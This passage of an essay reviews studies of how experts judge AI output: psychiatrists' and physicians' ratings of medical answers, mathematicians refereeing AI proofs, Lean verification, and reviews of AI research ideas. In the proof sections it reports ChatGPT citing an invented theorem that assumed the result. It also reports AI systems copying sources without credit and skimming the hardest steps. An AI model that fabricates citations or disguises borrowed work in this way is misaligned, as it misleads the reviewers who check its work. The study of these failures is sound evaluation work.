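Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three raters were applying coherent but incompatible clinical principles. They argue that more calibration would only force someone to abandon one of those principles. This is convincing for the boundaries scores, because one rater gave the same score 332 times, which is very unlikely to be accidental.

Their supporting argument from Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance, is weaker. Alpha was −0.203 for boundaries, which they take to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. But a large difference in strictness can make alpha negative by itself. C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A had rated 4, but also to 92% of all replies.

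The scores for potential harm are harder to interpret because the paper first describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm. C averaged over 4.7 on both harm scales, so C thought the replies were either almost harmless or very dangerous. The paper describes C as the strictest rater throughout, which is only true if high scores mean more harm.

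The psychiatrists disagreed more over replies that might support suicidal thoughts or reinforce hallucinations than over replies about ADHD. This could be because they tolerated risk differently, but the gap in disagreement between the suicide and ADHD replies was only 0.14 of a point (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26).

The study had only three raters, so each "clinical framework" is represented by one person. Nobody knows whether a second safety-minded psychiatrist would have scored the replies as A did, and people can often find a principle to explain ratings they have already given. The rubric was new, and no psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so the study couldn't measure how much of the disagreement was noise. The psychiatrists saw one reply at a time, with no patient history. B pointed out that raters have to imagine who is receiving the reply, and may imagine different people. Missing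 information may therefore explain some of the disagreement.

### Replacing scales with a checklist

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025, replaces broad scales with specific yes-or-no criteria. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to produce 5,000 health conversations and more than 48,000 criteria. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is nervous about starting insulin because she fears needles:

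| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 |
| Says how to monitor safety | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
| Recommends consulting a professional about doses | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Explains things in an overly complex way | −2 |

A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the 22 points available. An answer that meets all four positive criteria but invents a clinical detail scores 14 ÷ 22, or 0.64.

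Physicians still disagreed about whether answers met such criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, who split on 22.5% of the cases. Because the physicians said "met" 77% of the time, two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.37.

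Their analysis gives less support to the idea of principled disagreement. Consistent differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians split on 28% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, but on only 13% of cases where the medicine was unsettled, the same rate as where nothing was uncertain.

But these verdicts covered only 34 criteria, which OpenAI had selected because physicians strongly agreed that they mattered. OpenAI might have left out a criterion like C's compulsory disclaimer. HealthBench therefore can't show how common principled disputes are, although it shows that physicians often disagree even when no principle is in dispute.

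Physicians still disagree when they grade better models. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the medical tool OpenEvidence. The physicians agreed with each other 74% to 77% of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five qualities and 0.09 on how easily a reader could verify the answer.

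### When physicians could no longer improve the answers

OpenAI also asked physicians to write HealthBench answers, either from scratch or starting from answers by AI models.

| Answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 0.13 |
| Physicians with answers from September 2024 models | 0.31 |
| Physicians with answers from April 2025 models | 0.48 |
| April 2025 models alone | 0.49 |

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians improved the older models' answers but could not improve the newer models' answers. The physicians may no longer have been able to see what was wrong with the newer answers.

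The HealthBench score rewards thoroughness, since 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) found in *MeditronFO* that extra medical training raised one model's score by 9.9 points out of 100, but by only 4.6 after a correction for length. Doctors using their own judgment tend to shorten answers. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors edited 34 of 144 AI answers to patients, typically shortening the ones they edited from about 356 characters to 264.

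Suppose a physician edits the insulin answer that scored 0.64. She deletes the invented detail, which is the only false statement, but also cuts the passages about needles and doses to keep the answer short. The score drops to 12 ÷ 22, or 0.55, even though she caught the error. Another physician might notice that an answer is dangerous without being able to write a better one. And if the newer answers contained few errors, even a perfect checker would have had little to fix. The experiment therefore didn't measure how well physicians can tell good answers from bad ones, and it couldn't show an expert advantage because it had no novices to compare them with.

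The scores depend somewhat on the setup. When Inspect Evals reran the test with a different grading model on 250 conversations, some models' scores changed by almost 0.1. This matters less for the comparison between 0.48 and 0.49, because the same grader scored both.

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 cases that adjusts scores for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026). Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 out of 100, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. Unlike in the earlier editing experiment, these physicians wrote their own answers instead of editing a model's, so the result is even weaker evidence of how well they check AI work.

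### Letting a model do the grading

Physicians' time is expensive, so researchers increasingly use models as graders. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, compared three leading models with physicians on five tasks. The table shows how often physicians gave the same score as each other, and how often the best model for each task matched a physician's score.

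| Task | Physicians with each other | Best model with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| NEJM Healer teaching cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Published diagnostic puzzles | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Decisions about managing patients | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Models matched the physicians on only three of the five tasks, the ones where physicians agreed least with each other. Matching physicians is a low standard when they disagree with each other a third of the time. On the landmark cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only about 30% of the time. A hospital would need some physicians' scores even to choose a model.

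Buckley and colleagues then fine-tuned a much smaller model on between 2 and 46 scored cases per task. It matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians on three of the five tasks. But a model trained this way also learns to be as lenient as the panel. One common marking scheme gives credit if the right diagnosis appears anywhere in a list of ten. Under that scheme, GPT-5 solved 42% of the published puzzles from roughly the first 40 words, but only 12% of its first guesses were right.

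The choice of test cases can also make a model grader look more accurate than it is. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested theirs on 576 pairs of answers where all the clinicians had preferred the same answer. This gives a clean answer key but leaves out every pair the clinicians disagreed on. In a separate check of 60 items from the project's training data, one clinician rejected 10, six for factual errors and four for hallucinations (made-up claims). Two model judges caught only three of the factual errors and one of the hallucinations.

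### Clinicians and lay people with the same answer key

Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MedHalu*, gave experts and novices the same 500 health answers. GPT-3.5 had written deliberately wrong answers to real health questions, so the researchers knew in advance which were wrong. The experts were 30 people with at least an undergraduate degree in health or medicine, and the novices were 30 people with no such background. About three-quarters of the answers in the full collection were wrong. If the sample had the same mix, the published results imply roughly these rates:

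| Questions | Judges | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on health articles | Experts | 78% | 10% | 2.1 |
| | Novices | 59% | 9% | 1.6 |
| About medicines | Experts | 73% | 27% | 1.2 |
| | Novices | 55% | 33% | 0.6 |
| Sent by the public to a medical library | Experts | 60% | 44% | 0.4 |
| | Novices | 47% | 39% | 0.2 |

The experts did better on all three sets, mostly because they caught more of the wrong answers. They said they had checked the answers against their own knowledge and trusted medical sites. Neither group did well on the public's questions, which were much longer.

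This is good evidence that training helps people catch factual errors, but the errors came from an old model that was made to give wrong answers. One answer blamed pneumonia on cold temperatures and dairy products. Current models' mistakes are likely to be subtler, and practising doctors might do better than people with a health degree. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.83 between the experts and the answer key, which is too high to be consistent with its accuracy figures.

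Lay people can also miss naturally occurring errors. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* that lay people rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid as doctors' answers. Four physicians had decided which AI answers were accurate, so the study could not test whether those physicians missed errors too.

### What an average hides

Those four physicians voted "yes", "maybe" or "no" on whether each answer was accurate. An answer counted as highly accurate even if two of them voted "maybe", so the label did not record their doubts.

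Averaging scores loses more when experts disagree on principle. If expert A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and expert C gives it 2, the average is 3, which neither would defend. A model trained on such averages would learn a standard that no psychiatrist in the study held. Jafari and colleagues therefore want researchers to report agreement separately for each quality and to ask experts to state their clinical approach before rating.

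Not every disagreement deserves this treatment. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Averaging is a reasonable way to handle that kind of inconsistency, and when doctors disagree because they lack information, the researcher can supply it. Asking the same experts to rate the same replies again some weeks later, as fingerprint researchers did with examiners, would help distinguish these cases. If A and C each repeated their own scores and still disagreed with each other, noise would be a poor explanation.

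Researchers can also clarify some disputes by splitting the question. Anyone can check whether a reply says it comes from an AI, but somebody has to decide whether the reply must say so. A crisis line that wants the disclaimer could then use C's ratings instead of the average.

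## Mathematicians refereeing AI proofs

A proof either establishes its theorem or has a gap, so mathematicians grading one have less room to disagree on principle than psychiatrists rating a chatbot's manner. But finding the gap can take a specialist days. In 2026 a group of research mathematicians ran three rounds of a test called First Proof, which gives some idea of how well specialists judge AI proofs and how long it takes them.

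### The first round

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten problems from their own research and gave everyone a week to try solving them with any AI system. The problems were lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger theorem. The team had already proved all ten but had not released the proofs. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the team had found that AI systems could write a confident proof of every problem, but only two of those proofs were correct.

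OpenAI then posted ten solutions that an unreleased model had produced with feedback from human experts. The company's chief scientist said that six had a high chance of being correct. Outside mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI later lowered its count to at least five and accepted that one proof it had been confident about was wrong. The experts who gave feedback may never have approved that proof, so this is only weak evidence that specialists passed a bad one.

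Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said the models had together solved perhaps eight of the problems and produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes two typical faults. A model would cite a real result but overstate it, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, remarked that no human who understood the vocabulary would make such mistakes. Fluent use of that vocabulary was therefore no longer a reliable sign of understanding.

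The first round had no funding and no formal grading, only a message board where mathematicians discussed the solutions. The organisers found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", according to Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. They recruited referees for the second round.

### Thirty referees, 39 solutions

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten new unpublished problems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and have them check each other's work. The organisers ran every system themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. One system produced nothing on one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions.

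The organisers recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, all experts in the problem's field. They met at Harvard for two days in June. Each solution carried a random animal name instead of the system's name, and two or three referees reported on it. They gave most weight to correctness and chose one of four grades:

- essentially flawless, with only stylistic objections
- minor revisions, for a few errors that are easy to correct
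- major revisions, for a flaw that would take significant work to repair
- reject, for a strategy that nobody can clearly salvage

When referees were unsure whether a gap was minor or major, the organisers asked them to call it minor if they would trust a mathematician from the field to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. The first two grades counted as a pass. An editorial board read the reports and settled on one verdict per solution.

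| System | Flawless | Minor | Major | Reject | Cost of running the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Momus had technical faults during its run, which may explain some of its rejections.

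The editors' summaries give the referees' recommendations for 24 of the solutions, and the referees agreed on the grade for 22 of them. The two exceptions were ProofCouncil's answers to Problems 1 and 8. One referee called the answer to Problem 1 "essentially flawless" and the other recommended "minor revisions." The referees of the answer to Problem 8 debated between major revisions and rejection, because the proof relied on a supposedly known fact that was probably true but appeared nowhere in the literature. The referees agreed on whether the solution should pass in all 24 cases. If two referees had each passed a third of these solutions at random, which is about the share that passed, they would have agreed on pass or fail only 56% of the time.

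The true level of agreement may be somewhat lower. The other 15 summaries do not list every grade, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that some answers fell close to the pass mark. Referees could also ask each other clarifying mathematical questions, so their verdicts were not fully independent. They still agreed far more than the psychiatrists did, partly because the proofs varied much more in quality than the chatbots' replies.

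Others can check many of the referees' objections, which matters because the referees' high agreement could reflect a shared blind spot. For one rejected solution to Problem 3, they constructed an explicit counterexample to a lemma on which the whole proof depended. In a solution to Problem 4, one referee noticed that multiplying every length by c would multiply the left side of a claimed inequality by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵, so the inequality could not hold at every scale. Anyone who follows that argument can confirm that the rejection was right without relying on the referee's credentials.

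Acceptances are harder to verify, because a referee who passes a proof reports only that they found no serious error. The organisers planted no errors and had no separate answer key for the proofs, so the rate of false acceptance is unknown. All three referees found UCLA's solution to Problem 6 correct, but one called it "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

### The errors they caught

Problem 4, from Larry Guth of MIT, concerns maps from one four-dimensional box onto another that do not enlarge the area of any surface inside the first box. Solvers had to prove that such a map puts certain limits on the boxes' side lengths. In its solution, which cost $10 to generate, ChatGPT stated a "Quoted Theorem", attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, and easily derived the result from it.

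The theorem ChatGPT cited does not appear in Guth's paper. ChatGPT had invented it, and it was essentially equivalent to the problem, so the proof assumed what it was supposed to prove. All three referees noticed. Someone who checked only whether each line followed from the previous one would have found nothing wrong. An outsider could have looked up Proposition 9.1, but would then have had to decide whether a differently worded statement meant the same thing. Specialists had another reason for suspicion because Guth was unlikely to pose a problem that his published paper had already solved.

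ChatGPT made a subtler mistake on Problem 5, which asked whether a system that fluctuates randomly over time can have more than one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT's proof required a certain property to hold from every starting point, but the published result it cited guarantees the property only from "almost every" starting point, which allows exceptions with total probability zero. Those exceptions were the central difficulty in this problem. All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors remarked that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

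In many solutions, referees saw the AI systems work through routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. UCLA's solution to Problem 9 included an explanation that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8 covered easy material at length, then dealt with the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited irrelevant books and papers. A reader who samples a few steps of such a proof will mostly land on correct ones. To catch the problem, a referee needs enough experience in the field to know which step is the hard one.

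The experienced referees still accepted an unfamiliar approach. ProofCouncil solved Problem 5 differently from the human authors and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

The referees also caught uncredited borrowing. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a paper on a closely related question by Richard Schwartz, the problem's author. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that several solutions copied phrases from the paper line by line without citing it. The organisers had told referees not to fail a correct proof for bad citations, so these solutions passed with minor revisions. A journal would probably have rejected one of them immediately.

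First Proof had no novice group, so it did not measure the expert advantage. That advantage is almost certainly large, because most people could not understand the problems. Comparing experts with graduate students or mathematicians from neighbouring fields would reveal more than comparing them with novices, since a journal short of specialists might turn to those groups. The referees also had an easier job than a journal's referees would have with an open problem, because human mathematicians had already solved every problem and the referees could compare the AI solutions with the human ones. They could quickly reject two solutions in which the AI tried to prove the opposite of the known answer.

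### The cost of expert checking

Thirty referees worked for two days, which is 60 days of specialists' time, or about a day and a half per solution. ChatGPT's solutions cost about $12 each to generate. Lauren Williams of Harvard, another of the organisers, called grading them "kind of a painful, thankless task". Refereeing a typical proof takes half a year or more, but the meeting compressed the process into two days.

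A third round followed in October, again with ten problems and 30 referees. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on newer OpenAI models, solved nine problems. GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven, for a total of $36. Between them, the systems solved all ten. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000 to run and made major errors in every solution it submitted.

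This time, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative average scores for exposition. Better AI systems will therefore not necessarily write proofs that are easier to check.

The organisers also tried to reduce the number of bad proofs. They scored correctness from −1 to 1, so that submitting nothing scored better than submitting a wrong answer. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to answer five problems. That saved the referees some work, but only three of its five submitted solutions were correct, so its submissions were no more reliable than Astra's.

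By then, stronger unreleased models were producing proofs far faster than referees could read them. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that within four days, 3 proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics. If each paper took as much specialist time as a First Proof solution, checking them all would take about 1,100 days. Many would take longer, since First Proof's second round limited solutions to about a dozen pages and one of OpenAI's papers is 199 pages long.

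Some reviewers save time by judging a proof without checking it for errors. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist with no mathematical training, describes submitting a long proof of a well-known open problem about magic squares to a number theory journal. The reviewer did not look for an error, explaining that such proofs almost always contain one and that few number theorists would agree to search for it. This policy was sensible, and correct in Fukui's case. In signal detection terms, however, it sets a strict threshold without discriminating between correct and incorrect proofs, so a reviewer who applied it to every such paper would also reject the rare correct proof.

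The reviewer suggested that Fukui rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Fukui had never used Lean, but spent several months rewriting the proof with the help of AI coding agents. Fukui had to state the last step as a separate claim, which revealed that the original manuscript contained no proof of it.

### Letting a computer check the steps

In Lean, both the theorem and its proof are computer code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. The author's reputation and the polish of the writing don't affect the result, and the kernel checks a hard step even when the steps around it look careful.

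Mathematicians had turned to such tools before AI wrote proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof had some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees said they were only "99% certain" it was correct and could not check all the computations. Hales and his collaborators completed a computer-checked version in 2014.

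Checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, took about a day. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof, which he wrote with Anthropic's Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, with no paper for a referee to read. Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics surrounding the argument. Dozens of people rebuilt the proof on their own computers, and several independently written checkers accepted it. Using several checkers guards against a fault in any single kernel, and Lean's kernel has had at least one serious bug. The next day, two organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the result.

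The kernel checks whether the proof establishes the theorem as written in code, but somebody still has to check that the code expresses the intended theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, this was fairly easy because Mathlib's contributors had written the formal statement years earlier.

Such statements can go wrong in small ways. The mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers greater than zero when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The resulting statement is false, so nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If the code covered only natural numbers below zero, the kernel would accept a proof, because the statement would be true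 simply because no such numbers exist.

Checking the statement can be a large job in itself. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. In a recent computer-checked proof of it, the relevant definitions run to about 5,600 lines. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The strongest evidence that they are right is that the theorem has a proof, since leaving a group out of the list would make the theorem false. But the proof does not rule out a definition so broad that it adds extra groups to the list, because the theorem would then be weaker and still provable.

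Sometimes the code does not even state the main result. This was true of about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code might have assumed that a computer had checked its main result.

### What the Yang–Mills committee checked

The quantum Yang–Mills proof shows how much experts may still have to do after a computer has checked a proof. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and mathematicians had long lacked a proof that a quantum version of it exists in four dimensions. In autumn 2026, OpenAI gave a computer-checked proof to five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in their second statement, on 3 November, that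 they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

The committee found a problem that the kernel could not have detected. The formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. In their fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question for such a problem is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Kernels also do not check attribution, and the committee found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on.

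Fukui argues that computer checking makes peer review unnecessary for deciding whether a proof establishes a given formal statement, and shifts human judgement to choosing the statement and understanding why it is true. The Riemann and Yang–Mills proofs support this. But the human work is not necessarily small. In *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026), it also has no natural end, because mathematicians reuse definitions in later proofs and the libraries that contain them keep changing. Guu calls the backlog of unchecked meanings "semantic debt" and warns that people will be tempted to produce more code instead of checking those meanings.

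Formal proofs could also help test the referees. If somebody translated First Proof's 17 passing solutions into Lean and checked the statements carefully, the gaps they found would give the first estimate of how often specialists pass a defective AI proof.

The Yang–Mills committee has already had to release material before checking it. Its members at first withheld OpenAI's files while they reviewed them, which caused considerable controversy. On 25 November they published everything they were still withholding and marked the items they had not yet reviewed as unassessed. They have also received several submissions from other people working on the same theory, and cannot promise to review them all.

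## Researchers judging AI-produced ideas, reports and papers

A researcher judging a proposed experiment has to guess how it will turn out, whereas a referee can check a proof as soon as it exists. Two linked studies tested such guesses about AI's research ideas. Experts first rated the AI's ideas as more novel than human ones. Other researchers then spent months carrying out some of the ideas, and the AI's lead disappeared.

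### Rating ideas before anyone has tried them

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 79 reviewers from natural language processing to judge proposals for new ways of prompting language models. All had published at least two papers, and 72 had reviewed for a major AI conference or journal. Forty-nine researchers, 24 of them also reviewers, wrote one proposal each, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI's proposals from the human ones were right only 50% of the time.

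On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the AI's ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a significant difference. The overall scores were nearly equal, at 4.85 for the AI's ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas.

The way the ideas were chosen favoured the AI. For each topic, the system generated 4,000 ideas, of which about 200 were distinct, and submitted the ones it ranked highest. The human writers spent an average of five and a half hours each, and 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot. On average, the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas, so the reviewers were comparing the AI's top-ranked ideas with fairly ordinary human ones.

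The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. Si and colleagues split them into two halves and tested how well one half's scores predicted which ideas the other half ranked in the top or bottom quarter. The predictions were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Conference reviewers, who read finished papers, reach 66% to 72% on the same measure.

### Rating them again afterwards

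In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI's. The researchers chose their topics, but each received a random idea within them. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote it up as a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

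| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

On all four measures, scores for the AI ideas fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points, significantly more than scores for the human ideas. The human ideas ended with higher scores on every measure, but none of those differences is significant when each project counts once.

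Effectiveness is the closest thing to a gold standard in this study, because reviewers had to predict whether a method would beat existing ones before the experiments and could check the results afterwards. In the follow-up's scoring guide, 6 means noticeable improvements on some tests, 5 means mixed results and 3 means mostly ineffective. The reviewers had expected the AI's methods to work reasonably well, but on average the methods did not.

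Many of the first reviewers had assumed the experiments would succeed. One wrote that a proposal would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers of the finished papers could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI proposals also required more work than anyone could finish in three months. One called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer had praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers dropped human evaluations from six AI ideas in this way, but excluding those ideas barely changes the results.

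Selection may explain part of the fall. If the AI picks the best-looking of 200 ideas, that idea will look about 2.7 standard deviations better than average. But if apparent quality has a correlation of only 0.2 with real quality, the idea's expected quality is 0.55 standard deviations above average. The human ideas went through no comparable selection, so they should fall less. This explanation works only if the AI ranker and the reviewers tended to misjudge ideas in the same way, and the evidence on that is mixed. The ranker picked the accepted paper from a pair of conference submissions 71% of the time, but it agreed with the reviewers of these ideas only 53% of the time.

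Early scores were also poor predictors of which individual ideas would do well. Depending on the measure, their correlation with the later scores ranged from −0.08 to 0.21 for human ideas and from −0.32 to 0.17 for AI ideas. With so few projects, all of these correlations could be due to chance, and noisy ratings could hide a modest real relationship. Still, choosing projects by their early scores would probably have worked little better than choosing at random.

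Neither study included novices, so the studies show how hard it is for experts to judge untested ideas, but not whether experts judge them better than novices do.

### Copied ideas

The novelty scores for the AI's ideas fell by a full point, even though an idea doesn't become less original when it fails. Some of the ideas may never have been as original as they looked. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that AI research documents contained copied ideas and to search for the sources. The experts examined 50 documents, of which 36 were new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' system and 14 were examples that developers of AI research systems had already published.

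The experts judged that 18 of the 50 had copied a method outright or borrowed a large part of it without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers behind the apparent sources, who confirmed 12 cases (24% of the 50). Five of those 12 were among the 14 published examples, including two of the four that Si and colleagues had chosen to show.

One of these two proposed a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Each part of the method matched a part of an existing paper under a new name. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly the points in a network are connected, was called a "resonance graph" in the proposal. Si and colleagues' reviewers had not noticed the match, although reviewers in that study linked to existing papers in 80 of their 298 reviews to argue that an idea was not new.

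Telling experts to expect copying may also have led them to wrongly flag more proposals. Gupta and Pruthi included no human proposals, so nobody knows how many the same experts would have flagged. In four cases, the source's authors lowered the experts' similarity score by two or more points on a five-point scale. Authors may also be quick to see their own work in somebody else's. But the confirmed cases are public, so readers can compare the documents themselves.

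Recognising a copy seems to be much easier than finding the original. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Given both documents, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognised about 89% of the copies. When they had to search for the original, they caught 69% and 51% respectively. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 copies it checked. Newer models may search better, but a specialist who remembers the original paper has an advantage.

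### When complex writing stops being a good sign

New terminology can make an old idea look original, and sophisticated prose can make a weak paper look strong. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025, in *Science*) examined how writing relates to quality in papers from three large preprint servers, where researchers post work before journal review. The study used a text detector to estimate which papers a language model had helped to write. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance that a paper would go on to be published if it was written without such help, but a lower chance if it was AI-assisted.

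In the lens model's terms, the cue's validity reversed for AI-assisted papers, so an editor who still relied on it would misjudge them. Since editors often don't know which papers had AI help, the cue also becomes less useful for judging submissions overall.

The study does not show that complex prose misled expert reviewers. Its measure of quality was publication, which depends on reviewers' decisions. If reviewers had simply rewarded complex prose, the relationship between complexity and publication would have stayed positive among AI-assisted papers. They may have judged the research rather than the writing, or recognised the AI's style and marked papers down for it. Authors with weak results may also have relied more on AI. The study was observational, so it can't separate these explanations.

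### The right field or the exact topic

Reviewers who look past the writing still need to know the subject, and many know the field but not the exact topic. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that difference matters, using reports that AI tools wrote to answer computer-science questions. A language model had graded the reports for a benchmark, and the researchers compared its grades with those of five freelance experts.

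In the first condition, four of the five experts each judged reports on five existing questions in or near their own areas. In the second, all five experts wrote their own questions on topics they knew very well. The researchers checked whether the expert and the model favoured the same report in each pair.

| What the expert and the model judged | Agreement, near-specialists | Agreement, specialists on the exact topic |
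|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the question | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of what a good answer needs | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether citations fully supported the claims | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of all the ratings | 66.7% | 58.7% |

Specialists agreed with the model more about relevance but less about citations and overall. With 60 comparisons in one condition and 75 in the other, the margin of error on the 11-point gap in relevance is at least ±17 points, so any of these differences could be due to chance. Higher agreement is also not necessarily a good sign, because specialists who notice faults the model misses should agree with it less.

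The experts then reconsidered 151 disagreements about relevance, seeing the model's verdict and, where available, its reasons. Near-specialists and specialists each kept their own verdict only about 15% to 17% of the time. In the remaining cases, near-specialists were more likely to switch to the model's answer, while specialists were more likely to call the disagreement subjective. This difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test treats 151 decisions by at most five people as independent.

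Some of this deference may have been sensible, since a good explanation can teach a near-specialist why a paragraph matters. But without an answer key, nobody can tell how often the experts abandoned a correct judgment. A hospital or laboratory that shows its reviewers the AI's reasoning should at least record their judgments before they read it.

### Authors questioned an AI about their own papers

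Even scientists can overlook basic errors in what an AI writes about their own papers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had ten scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years' research experience, each question an AI system about three of their own papers.

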